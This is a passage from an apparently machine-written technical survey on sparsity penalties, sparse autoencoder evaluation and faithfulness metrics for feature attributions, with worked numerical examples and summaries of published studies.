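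A penalty discourages using more features, while a budget limits the number directly. With γ = 0 and a budget of one feature, the best explanation in the example is (4, 0, 0), with an error of 1. The L1 penalty with λ = 2 also keeps one feature, but it shrinks the value to 3, which raises the error to 2. A budget is convenient when the reader's needs are fixed, as with a lender that gives at most four reasons. A penalty lets complex cases use more features than simple ones, but the researcher learns how many only after fitting the explanation.

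A researcher can also put the limit on fidelity. Effective complexity, a measure in the survey by Chen and colleagues, is the smallest number of features that keeps the expected error within a chosen tolerance. In the example, a tolerance of 1.5 requires one feature and a tolerance of 0.5 requires two.

Penalties and budgets can lead to different explanations when features interact. Suppose the lowest possible error is 10 with no features, 8 with one and 0 with two. With an L0 penalty of weight λ, one feature is better than none only if λ is below 2, and better than two only if λ is above 8. No penalty weight therefore selects one feature, but a budget of one does, despite the large error. The penalty is safer here because one of the two interacting features explains very little without the other.

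Since no weight is obviously correct, researchers usually try several and plot the error against sparsity. Comparing methods at a single point on this trade-off curve can be misleading. With λ = 1 and γ = 0, the L1 penalty gives (3.5, 0, 0.5), with an error of 0.5, while a budget of one feature gives an error of 1. But the L1 solution uses two features, and a budget of two would give no error. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, recommends training each new design at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, alongside comparable baselines. Many of its test scores depend strongly on sparsity, so a new design can seem better just because it is more or less sparse.

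Methods may also need different numbers of features because they have different goals. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), which explains neural networks that process graphs, has separately trained versions for necessary and sufficient explanations. Suppose a bank approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. Keeping either feature is sufficient to preserve the approval, but reversing the approval requires removing both. Even at equal sparsity, comparing the two kinds of explanation would be a poor way to judge which method is better.

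#### Automatic control of the weight

A researcher can set a target for sparsity and let a controller adjust λ during training, instead of choosing λ directly. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for an SAE that represents each step of a language model's written reasoning as one sparse code. A decoder reconstructs the text of the step from this code and the preceding steps. The controller averages the code's L1 size over multiple training updates, then raises λ by 1% if the average is above the target or lowers it by 1% if the average is below, so doubling λ takes about 70 adjustments. Upper and lower limits on λ prevent extreme values early in training.

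The controller removes the problem of scale in the reconstruction error, but the researcher still has to choose the target. Yang and colleagues set it at 10, which limits the L1 size rather than the number of active latents. In the three-feature example, a target of 3 can produce different numbers of active features. With γ = 0, a controller would settle at λ = 2, which gives one active feature, (3, 0, 0). With γ = 1, it would settle at λ = 4/3, which gives three, (2, 2/3, 1/3).

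Yang and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each latent to stop the SAE from relying on tiny values. When they estimate how much information the code can carry, they assume that a usable value is about four times that standard deviation, or 0.04. A total of 10 could then be split among 250 latents.

### Collapse to an empty explanation

With λ = 2 and γ = 1, the true attributions (4, 0, 1) have a loss of 26, made up of 10 for sparsity and 16 for smoothness. The empty explanation (0, 0, 0) has a lower loss of 17, though it isn't the optimum, because (5/3, 1/3, 0) has a loss of 12.3. Once λ reaches 8, which is twice the largest effect, the empty explanation becomes the optimum for any value of γ.

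In this example, only the fidelity error prevents a collapse. In a loss with more terms, it is harder to tell which terms prevent one. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing terms one at a time. The paper's system, XSEC, classifies security data such as PDF files and network traffic, and explains each prediction as it makes it.

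XSEC learns ten masks for each class and uses the same masks for every input. Each mask selects some of the input features. An encoder turns the selected features into a vector, which XSEC compares with a learned prototype, a typical vector for the class. The similarities determine the prediction. To explain the prediction, XSEC adds up the masks of the most similar prototypes for the predicted class, weighted by similarity. The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms.

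| Term | What lowers it | Value if every mask is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Predicting the correct class | The error of a constant guess |
| Sparsity | Masks that select few features | 0 |
| Binary masks | Mask values close to 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Clustering | Vectors close to a prototype of the correct class | 0, if the prototypes equal the encoder's output for an empty input |
| Mask similarity | Masks that select different features | Undefined (zero divided by zero) |

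XSEC trains the classifier and its explanation together, so it uses the prediction error instead of the fidelity error. For two equally common classes, a constant guess has a prediction error of ln 2, or about 0.69. Without the mask-similarity term, this error is the only penalty for empty masks.

Shreekumar and colleagues measured fidelity by changing some of an input's features and checking the prediction. For instance, randomising the features that an explanation selects should change the prediction, while randomising all the others should not. They varied the number of selected features to compare methods at equal sizes. Removing the sparsity, binary-mask or clustering term reduced fidelity on several of the five datasets. Removing the sparsity term also made the explanations less sparse, as expected.

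Removing the mask-similarity term had a more drastic effect, making the model predict the same class for every input. On a dataset of phishing websites, all the masks became zero, giving every feature an importance of zero. Shreekumar and colleagues explain that the sparsity and binary-mask terms push masks towards zero when no term penalises their similarity.

The mask-similarity term adds up the cosine similarities between pairs of masks. Cosine similarity ignores length, so shrinking all the masks towards zero leaves the term unchanged, and empty masks are not penalised directly. The term seems to prevent collapse by influencing the course of training, so it protects less reliably than a penalty on empty masks would.

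Another experiment supports this interpretation. With the complete loss and ten masks per class, XSEC's accuracy was 93.9% on the phishing dataset and 99.0% on the PDF dataset. With three masks per class, it was 50% on both, no better than a constant guess. Shreekumar and colleagues attribute the failure to insufficient capacity, but the weights may also have contributed. The mask-similarity term is a sum over all pairs of masks, while the sparsity term is an average over masks. With two classes, going from ten masks per class to three reduces the number of pairs from 190 to 15. The researchers kept the other settings the same, so the mask-similarity term became much weaker relative to the sparsity term.

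Shreekumar and colleagues measured fidelity, sparsity, speed, and whether repeated runs on the same input select the same features. Only the fidelity tests could reveal the collapse. Every version of XSEC, including the one with empty masks, had a perfect score for repeatability, and an empty explanation is also as sparse as possible and quick to compute.

### Whether a better curve gives better explanations

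Karvonen and colleagues tested whether SAE designs with a better trade-off curve also do better at the tasks people use SAEs for. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000.

One of their eight measures is a common version of fidelity to the output, called loss recovered:

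(H₀ − H\*) / (H₀ − H)

where H is the language model's ordinary loss, H\* is its loss with the SAE inserted, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 3, 3.35 and 10, the score is 0.95. Replacing a whole activation with zeros can do great damage, so a score close to 1 may still conceal a noticeable loss.

Other measures test whether a few latents isolate a concept. In one, a classifier learns to recognise professions from data in which profession is correlated with gender. Researchers then ablate a few gender-related latents, typically 20. If those latents capture only gender, the classifier should get better at recognising professions. In another test, researchers alter latents to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, then check whether it still gives French as the language spoken in Paris.

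At L0 values between 40 and 200, the Matryoshka SAE did best on five of the eight measures, even though it was slightly worse on the usual trade-off curve. Its advantage grew with dictionary size. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that a good trade-off curve is necessary but not sufficient, though it may not be necessary either, given Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results on artificial data.

Karvonen and Neel Nanda helped to develop both the benchmark and the Matryoshka SAE, so independent tests would be more convincing. One of the five measures is the rate of absorption, which the nested loss directly discourages. On several of the tasks, simpler baseline methods did better than any SAE, so the ranking can guide the choice among SAEs for these tasks but doesn't show whether to use one at all.

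#### Comparison with human labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared SAE latents with concepts that people had labelled in photographs. They trained the SAEs on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. One set of photographs had labels for 312 bird attributes, such as a striped breast, and the other for 80 kinds of object.

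Their matching score measures how well latents predict a label. For each concept, an algorithm chooses up to three latents and predicts that the concept is present if any of them is active. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of labelled images on which at least one chosen latent is active). For example, a latent that activates on half of the striped birds and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Adding a latent that activates only on the other half raises F1 to 1. Larger dictionaries offer more chances for accidental matches, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

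A latent can also match a label because it responds to something that often appears with the labeled feature. In one SAE, the latent that best matched "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes in general, including one with no visible ball. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one attribute or object. After filtering out failed edits, they had 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. Suppose the edits change birds' solid breasts to spotted ones. If the "spotted" latents are active in 10% of the original images and 60% of the edited ones, and the "solid" latents fall from 70% to 30%, the score is the rise plus the fall, or 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

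On the photographs of objects, reconstruction error fell steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, so the largest dictionary was best by the usual standard. But when the researchers edited the photographs, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained on CLIP responded best with dictionaries of roughly 512 to 1,024 latents. On the bird photographs, a larger TopK dictionary matched the labels better up to 2,048 latents, but its response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. The decline was milder for most SAEs trained on DINOv2.

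The number of active latents had a similar effect. Klotz and colleagues varied it from 8 to 128 in TopK SAEs with 1,024 latents. Values of 16 to 32 gave the best balance between matching the labels and responding to edits, although more active latents should make reconstruction easier. This range may not apply to language models, whose activations may contain a different number of features.

The results also complicate the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which responded less well than the other designs when objects were removed. Their best dictionary size on that test was larger, at 2,048 latents.

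The study has two main limitations. Latents get no credit for concepts that nobody labelled, so a large dictionary could contain many useful latents that these scores don't count. Some edits are also faulty. The researchers manually checked every scene pair in the final dataset, but only the bird pairs that an automatic filter had flagged. When they rechecked a sample of the unflagged bird pairs, they rejected 10.7%.

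The metrics also need testing. Two existing measures of whether each latent represents a single concept barely distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones on the bird photographs. Another, which measures whether similar images remain similar in the SAE's code, gave an untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones. Both of Klotz and colleagues' own scores were clearly lower for untrained SAEs than for trained ones.

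#### Different features from different seeds

Some researchers hope to use SAEs to list every feature in a model, which might let them verify, for example, that the model will never lie. Such a list would have to be the same each time they trained an SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training TopK SAEs with the same loss and the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

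They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They did this once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder weights, which determine when a latent activates. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this definition, two 32,768-latent SAEs trained on Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their latents. Two 131,000-latent SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents did not appear in any of the other eight. The proportion fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

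On average, the unshared latents scored lower than the shared ones on an automated interpretability test, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only one SAE could therefore miss interpretable features that would have appeared with another seed.

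Using a larger dictionary or allowing more active latents reduced the overlap between latents learned from different seeds, while longer training increased it. So two common ways to lower the reconstruction error also made the latents less reproducible. SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at similar sparsity. This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' finding that standard SAEs, trained with an L1 penalty, learned similar latents from different starting points.

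Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a unique list of the features the model uses. Greater agreement between seeds wouldn't by itself show that the latents are correct. Absorption lowers an L1 loss whatever the seed, so SAEs trained with that loss can all make the same mistake.

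## What a loss for attributions should measure

The loan example treated the measured effect of ablating an input as its correct attribution. That works for an additive model, where an input's effect doesn't depend on the values of the others. In most networks the inputs interact, so a researcher can measure several different effects of the same input and has to choose which one the loss should target.

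### Five targets

The function

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), so the output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Either feature is enough to raise the output to 1, as in a rule that applies a penalty if an applicant has missed a payment or exceeded a credit limit. For comparison, the table also includes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which needs both features to reach 1.

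| Target | What it measures | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local slope | The rate of change in the output as the feature changes slightly | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Path contribution | The feature's part of the rise as all features move together from the baseline to the input | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Removal | The fall in the output when only this feature returns to its baseline | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
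| Keeping alone | The rise above the baseline output when only this feature is present | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | The average rise when the feature arrives, over every order in which the features can arrive | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Every number in the table is correct. The path contribution is computed along a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). When either feature is enough, the output rises for the first half of the line and then stays at 1. Over that first half, the output has a slope of 1 with respect to each feature, so each gets an attribution of ½. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the features can be added. If feature 1 is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and feature 2 adds nothing. In the opposite order, feature 2 gets the whole rise, so each feature averages ½.

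These two targets agree here but not in general. If the input to f is (2, 1) instead, the path contributions are ⅔ and ⅓, because feature 1 increases twice as much as feature 2 while the output is rising. The Shapley values are still ½ each, because either feature alone would bring the output to 1.

The removal effects add up to 0 for one function and 2 for the other, although the output rises by 1 in both cases. Path contributions and Shapley values always add up to the total change, but they are ½ and ½ for both functions, so a reader can't tell from them whether correcting one feature would change nothing or remove the whole effect.

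### Completeness and its baseline

Like expected gradients, path contributions and Shapley values are complete, but here relative to a single baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, the path method in the table, and presents completeness as an axiom that a good method should satisfy.

Completeness makes sense only relative to a baseline. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a constant function. If a model outputs 5 for every input, no feature affects the output, so every attribution should be 0. But without a baseline, completeness would require the attributions to add up to 5. Subtracting the model's output at the baseline, which is also 5, makes the required total 0.

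Completeness also conflicts with the requirement that a feature with no effect near the input get no credit. Near (1, 1), small changes to either feature leave min(1, x₁ + x₂) at 1, so both features should get zero credit, but completeness requires their credits to sum to 1. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* proves that no method can satisfy both requirements for all functions. A researcher therefore has to choose whether a loss should reward local accuracy or a full account of the change from the baseline.

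Completeness does not determine how to divide the total among the features. A path that first moves feature 1 from 0 to 1 and then moves feature 2 gives attributions of (1, 0), which are also complete. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note counterexamples to earlier claims that integrated gradients is unique. They offer several sets of axioms that do single it out, each of which adds requirements to completeness. Accepting any one of these sets means accepting integrated gradients, but the proofs can't establish that the axioms fit what a reader wants to know.

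### The infidelity loss

Most of these targets can come from a single formula. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the infidelity of an attribution φ as the average of

(I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

over random perturbations I. The product I·φ is the change that the attributions predict when the input moves from x to x − I, and the bracket is the actual change. The researcher chooses the distribution of I.

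For min(1, x₁ + x₂), removing feature 1 corresponds to I = (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. Removing both features corresponds to I = (1, 1) and lowers the output by 1. The best attributions depend on which removals the loss includes:

- If it removes one feature at a time, the loss is the average of φ₁² and φ₂², and the best attributions are (0, 0).
- If it always removes both, the loss is (φ₁ + φ₂ − 1)², and any pair that adds up to 1 is optimal.
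- If it mixes the three removals equally, the best values satisfy 2φ₁ + φ₂ = 1 and φ₁ + 2φ₂ = 1, so both are ⅓.

The last answer matches none of the five targets. It is the optimum for the mixture, but it is a compromise that gets every removal in the mixture wrong. It predicts that removing one feature causes a fall of ⅓, when the true fall is 0, and that removing both causes a fall of ⅔, when the true fall is 1.

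Yeh and colleagues prove that several existing methods minimise infidelity for particular perturbations. The gradient minimises it for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and the removal effects do so for removing one feature at a time. If the only perturbation is a single jump to the baseline, any complete attribution minimises it. Shapley values require a particular weighting of the sets of removed features, in which removing everything has far more weight than any other removal. In the example, if removing both features has ten times the weight of each single removal, the optimum rises from ⅓ to 0.48, and it approaches ½ as the weight on removing both grows.

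The choice of perturbations also determines which explanation scores best, as the infidelity of three candidate explanations shows.

| Attributions | One feature at a time | Both together | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (½, ½) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| (⅓, ⅓) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Which explanation has the lowest infidelity depends on the perturbations used to define the loss, as Yeh and colleagues found in their experiments. When they defined infidelity by removing square patches from images of handwritten digits, the explanation that minimised this loss scored 0.46, compared with 1.20 for SHAP (an estimate of Shapley values) and 1.88 for integrated gradients. SHAP had the lowest infidelity when they used the perturbations that correspond to it.

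They also tested whether low infidelity helps people. They trained two classifiers on images with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the animal and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at explanations and guessed which half each classifier used.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 0.38 | 50% |
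| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Minimum infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

In this experiment, the perturbations removed either the left or the right half of the image, so the loss measured exactly what the participants had to work out. The result is good evidence for matching the perturbations to the reader's question, but the study is small and doesn't show that low infidelity helps with other questions.

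### The case for one general loss

If the best explanation depends on the choice of perturbations, a researcher might hope for one that is best under all of them. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *DeepFaith*, with a four-step argument.

1. Nobody has a list of true explanations to train on, so tests that remove features and record the change in the output are the best substitute.
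2. Ten widely used tests share a common structure. Four correlate the total attribution of the removed features with the change in the output, and six remove or restore features in order of importance.
3. If some explanation has the highest possible correlation for every collection of feature sets, it is optimal on all ten tests.
4. Researchers should therefore train a network to maximise this correlation.

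The third step is a theorem, but it assumes that such an explanation exists. It may not exist when features interact. Suppose a model computes

0.6 · min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.3 · x₃

and the input is (1, 1, 1), with zeros as the baseline. Removing feature 3 lowers the output by 0.3 and removing feature 2 has no effect, so feature 3 must have the higher attribution. But removing features 1 and 2 together lowers the output by 0.6, while removing features 1 and 3 lowers it by only 0.3. Since both pairs include feature 1, feature 2 must have the higher attribution. No set of attributions meets both conditions, so the theorem does not apply to this model.

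The second step also has a problem. To fit infidelity into the common structure, Guo and colleagues replace its squared error with a correlation, which ignores scale. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), attributions of 1/300 each have the same correlation with the three removal effects as attributions of ⅓ each. But the smaller attributions imply that removing both features will lower the output by less than 0.01, when it actually falls by 1. An applicant who wants to know how far her score would rise needs attributions of the right size, which a correlation can't check. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) still relies on this kind of score. It uses Faithfulness Estimate, which compares attributions with changes in the prediction on a scale from −1 to 1.

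Finally, the theorem holds the method of removal fixed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds that how attribution methods rank on two of the ten tests, deletion and insertion, depends heavily on the baseline. An explanation optimal with a blurred background might not be optimal with a black one.

### No explanation is best everywhere

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) also starts from a common formula but reaches the opposite conclusion. It shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, SHAP, gradients and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the explained model in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in how they generate the neighbouring points and in whether they match the model's outputs or its gradients.

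Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns linear explanations of nonlinear models. However accurate such an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the closest linear function. For example, the closest linear function to min(1, x₁ + x₂) on the square between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is ¼ + ½(x₁ + x₂), which is off by as much as ¼. Every other linear function is off by more than ¼ somewhere on the square. The constant 1 fits perfectly near (1, 1) but is off by 1 at the baseline, (0, 0).

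Supporters of a general loss can reply that the theorem guarantees only that some bad neighbourhood exists. The proof takes a point where the explanation fails and builds a neighbourhood around it, which may contain inputs nobody cares about. A single loss could still work well for all the inputs that matter in practice.

Han and colleagues argue that once a researcher has specified the neighbourhood, the best explanation is the one that minimises the error there. They also propose a minimum standard, which they call model recovery. If the explained model is itself linear, a method should be able to recover it exactly. Researchers can use this standard to rule out some methods without choosing a neighbourhood, but it doesn't help them choose among the methods that pass.

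### What complete attributions leave open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a stronger objection, which applies even near the input, to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

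Suppose two models each use a single feature x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 3. Model A's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 2, then falls to 1 at x = 3. Model B's output stays at 0 until x reaches 2, then rises to 1 at x = 3. Any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models, but a further increase in x would lower model A's output and raise model B's. The gradient distinguishes the two models because it is −1 for A and 1 for B.

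Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a complete and linear attribution method can give a feature any attribution value, whatever the model's local behaviour, provided that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions and the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest. A user who has only such an attribution therefore has no guarantee of doing better than random guessing at whether to increase or decrease a feature, or at whether the model responds to the feature at all.

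The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, and trained networks may behave more simply than the counterexamples. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. They also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to random.

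Complete attributions can still be correct despite these results. An attribution of 1 accurately describes the change between the baseline and the input for both model A and model B. But it is not advice about what to change next, so a loss that rewards completeness is unsuitable when readers want that advice.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model directly. Suppose that a user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 0.05 can move the output by at least 0.01, and that the output can't change faster than the feature does. By their formula, five random queries have a 92% chance of detecting such an effect. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

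Another option is to assume more about the model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that we can't conclude anything definite about a decision function from a single local explanation unless the function's developer also asserts that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. But simplicity alone may not be enough. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups instead. In min(1, x₁ + x₂), the pair would get a credit of 1, which is exactly the effect of removing both features, and the credit would not have to be split between them.

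Correlated features cause a further difficulty when several models fit the data equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear (they carry nearly the same information), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Stability here means agreement between models, not between similar inputs. If two equally accurate models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, any single ranking of the pair is wrong about one of the models. An explanation that is faithful to the bank's current model could therefore list different reasons after routine retraining, even if the new model is no more accurate.

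### Starting from the use of an explanation

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, but a list of attributions does not specify a claim about that behaviour. To write faithfulness as a formula, a researcher has to choose which inputs to compare, what change would support the explanation, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing measures in terms of these choices and argue that the explanation's intended use should determine as many of them as possible.

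Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that American lenders send to rejected applicants. They think the use of the notice justifies a reference close to the approval threshold, since the applicant wants to know why she was refused. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed using Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, then listing the factors with the largest shares. Their method allows a reference close to the threshold, though their illustration uses a more favourable profile. In the earlier loan example, the applicant scored 51.5, so a baseline at the threshold of 55 would leave 3.5 points to explain, compared with 8.5 for a baseline at the average score of 60.

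How to treat interactions is less clear. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to a measure of risk, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

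Ranking factors by their removal effects would solve this problem, but with a penalty like min(1, x₁ + x₂), correcting either factor alone has no effect, so the notice would omit both. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason against using Shapley values in some cases but does not fully determine what should replace them. Their approach rules out some losses but sometimes leaves more than one to choose from.

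### How much the metrics disagree

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two of the most common measures for text models, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score drops after deleting the features that an explanation selects, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is how much the score drops after deleting all the other features, and a small drop is good. The three-feature model above scores 0.9 with all its features present.

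| Selected feature | Fall after deleting it | Fall after keeping only it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Feature 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Feature 3 does better on comprehensiveness, and feature 1 does better on sufficiency. Both numbers are exact, so more data would not remove the disagreement.

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) finds that metrics also disagree on real models, and proposes comparing them by diagnosticity, the probability that a metric gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. To estimate it, researchers need pairs of explanations where they can safely assume which is more faithful, such as an attribution method's output and a random list.

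Faithfulness metrics can achieve higher diagnosticity by using the size of attributions as well as their order. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) introduces "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that use the attribution values instead of only selecting the highest-ranked words. Average diagnosticity rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency, and the soft versions did better in 16 of 18 comparisons. But the higher average is only slightly above one half, and the metrics still ranked different attribution methods as best.

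Using the values can also bias a metric. Methods that distribute their values differently may remove different amounts of information from the text, so the metric can penalise a method for how much it removes instead of what it removes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by normalising the scores by the expected information loss.

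Comparison with a random list is also a weak test, because a metric can score any sensible explanation above a random one and still fail to distinguish between two sensible ones. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) makes the comparison more controlled by editing language models, which gives researchers better grounds for calling one explanation faithful and another unfaithful. It also extends diagnosticity to natural-language explanations.

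### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these disputes by building a model in which certain features cannot affect the output. One existing test puts images of different classes in a grid and checks whether the attributions for a class fall on the image of that class. But the whole grid can influence the score, so credit on another image may be accurate. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) introduces a stricter test, DiFull. As *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes, DiFull passes each image through the network's spatial layers separately and gives each its own classification head. Other images then can't affect the score, so any credit they get is an error.

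At the network's first layer, methods based on backpropagation did poorly on the ordinary grid but almost perfectly on DiFull, so the poor results may reflect the classifier's real use of neighbouring images. At the final layer, several methods that weight a layer's activations did worse on DiFull than on the ordinary grid, because they credited two images of the same class when only one could affect the score.

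DiFull can expose false credit, but it can't show which target a loss should use. All five targets in the first table assign zero to any feature the model never uses, so all five would pass. They differ only in how they credit features that matter.

Another kind of test intervenes on the model and compares the results with the attributions. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this by steering 116 SAE latents. With a linear classifier, SHAP and integrated gradients correlated with the strength of the steering effects (0.26) but not significantly with their direction (−0.05). The classifier's own weights correlated with the direction at 0.41.

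A difference in targets may explain part of this gap. In a linear classifier, a latent's path contribution is its weight multiplied by its value minus its baseline. A latent with a positive weight therefore gets a negative attribution whenever it is below its baseline, even though increasing it would raise the classifier's output. The weight is the local slope, which is closer to what steering measures. Path contributions are therefore probably a poor training target for finding which latents to increase.

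### Judging a method by its own loss

Metrics can favour methods trained on similar formulas, as the Saliency Metric did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out the simplest case, in which methods that satisfy completeness by design trivially pass a test of completeness. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes a slower version, in which a score may be valid for the methods that exist when researchers first check it, but lose its validity as they develop new methods to raise it.

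Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how far a score can rise without any improvement in the explanations. They added a second network that detects whether an input is a complete text, only the words an explanation selected, or only the remaining words, which is possible because masked text looks different from ordinary text. Complete texts go to the original model as usual. When the input contains only the remaining words, the system assigns no confidence to the original answer, which maximises comprehensiveness.

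On film reviews, Hsia and colleagues' method raised the comprehensiveness score of LIME's explanations from 0.38 to 0.82. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's original score. The model's predictions on complete reviews did not change, and Hsia and colleagues report that the explanations generally stayed the same too. Their method alters the model being explained, so the result is mainly a warning for systems that train a model and its explanations together. A method that explains a fixed model can't raise its score this way.

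DeepFaith does explain fixed models, but its evaluation has a related weakness. Guo and colleagues collected explanations from existing methods, removed near-duplicates, and kept only those that scored well on all ten of their metrics. They trained a network with these examples and the correlation loss, and it had the highest overall score on the same ten metrics across 12 tasks. This shows that the training worked and that one network can do well on many metrics at once. It is much weaker evidence that the explanations would be more useful for a purpose the metrics don't measure.

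The training loss remains useful for checking the fit. For min(1, x₁ + x₂) with the three removals mixed equally, the lowest possible infidelity is 0.11. No pair of attributions can exactly predict the effects of all three removals, so a longer search won't help. Reporting the remaining error would let readers know that the features interact, which they can't see from the attributions of ⅓ and ⅓.

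Judging the explanation itself requires a test that was not part of training. Yeh and colleagues ran one by randomising the final layer of an image classifier and checking whether the explanations changed. When they ignored the signs of the attributions and compared only their sizes, the explanation optimised for square removal had a correlation of 0.28 with its counterpart for the randomised network. Gradients and integrated gradients had correlations of about 0.6, so they depended less on what the final layer had learned. With the signs included, all the methods had correlations below 0.2, and the optimised explanation no longer stood out.

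## Explainer networks and how they can satisfy a loss without explaining

An explainer network explains each input in a single pass, instead of running a separate optimisation for each one. Some explainers predict attribution scores, and the loss compares these with measured effects on the explained model. Others select a few features to show, and the loss measures how well a second network, called the predictor, can recover the answer from those features. Explainers that predict scores can be inaccurate. Those that select features can also reach a very low loss by showing features that have nothing to do with the answer.

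### Predicting Shapley values

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of the features, or about a million subsets for 20 features. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network to predict the values without computing any of them as training examples. Their loss is based on the weighted least-squares fit that produces Shapley values. The FastSHAP loss is the average of

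(v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ)², with the sum over the features i in S

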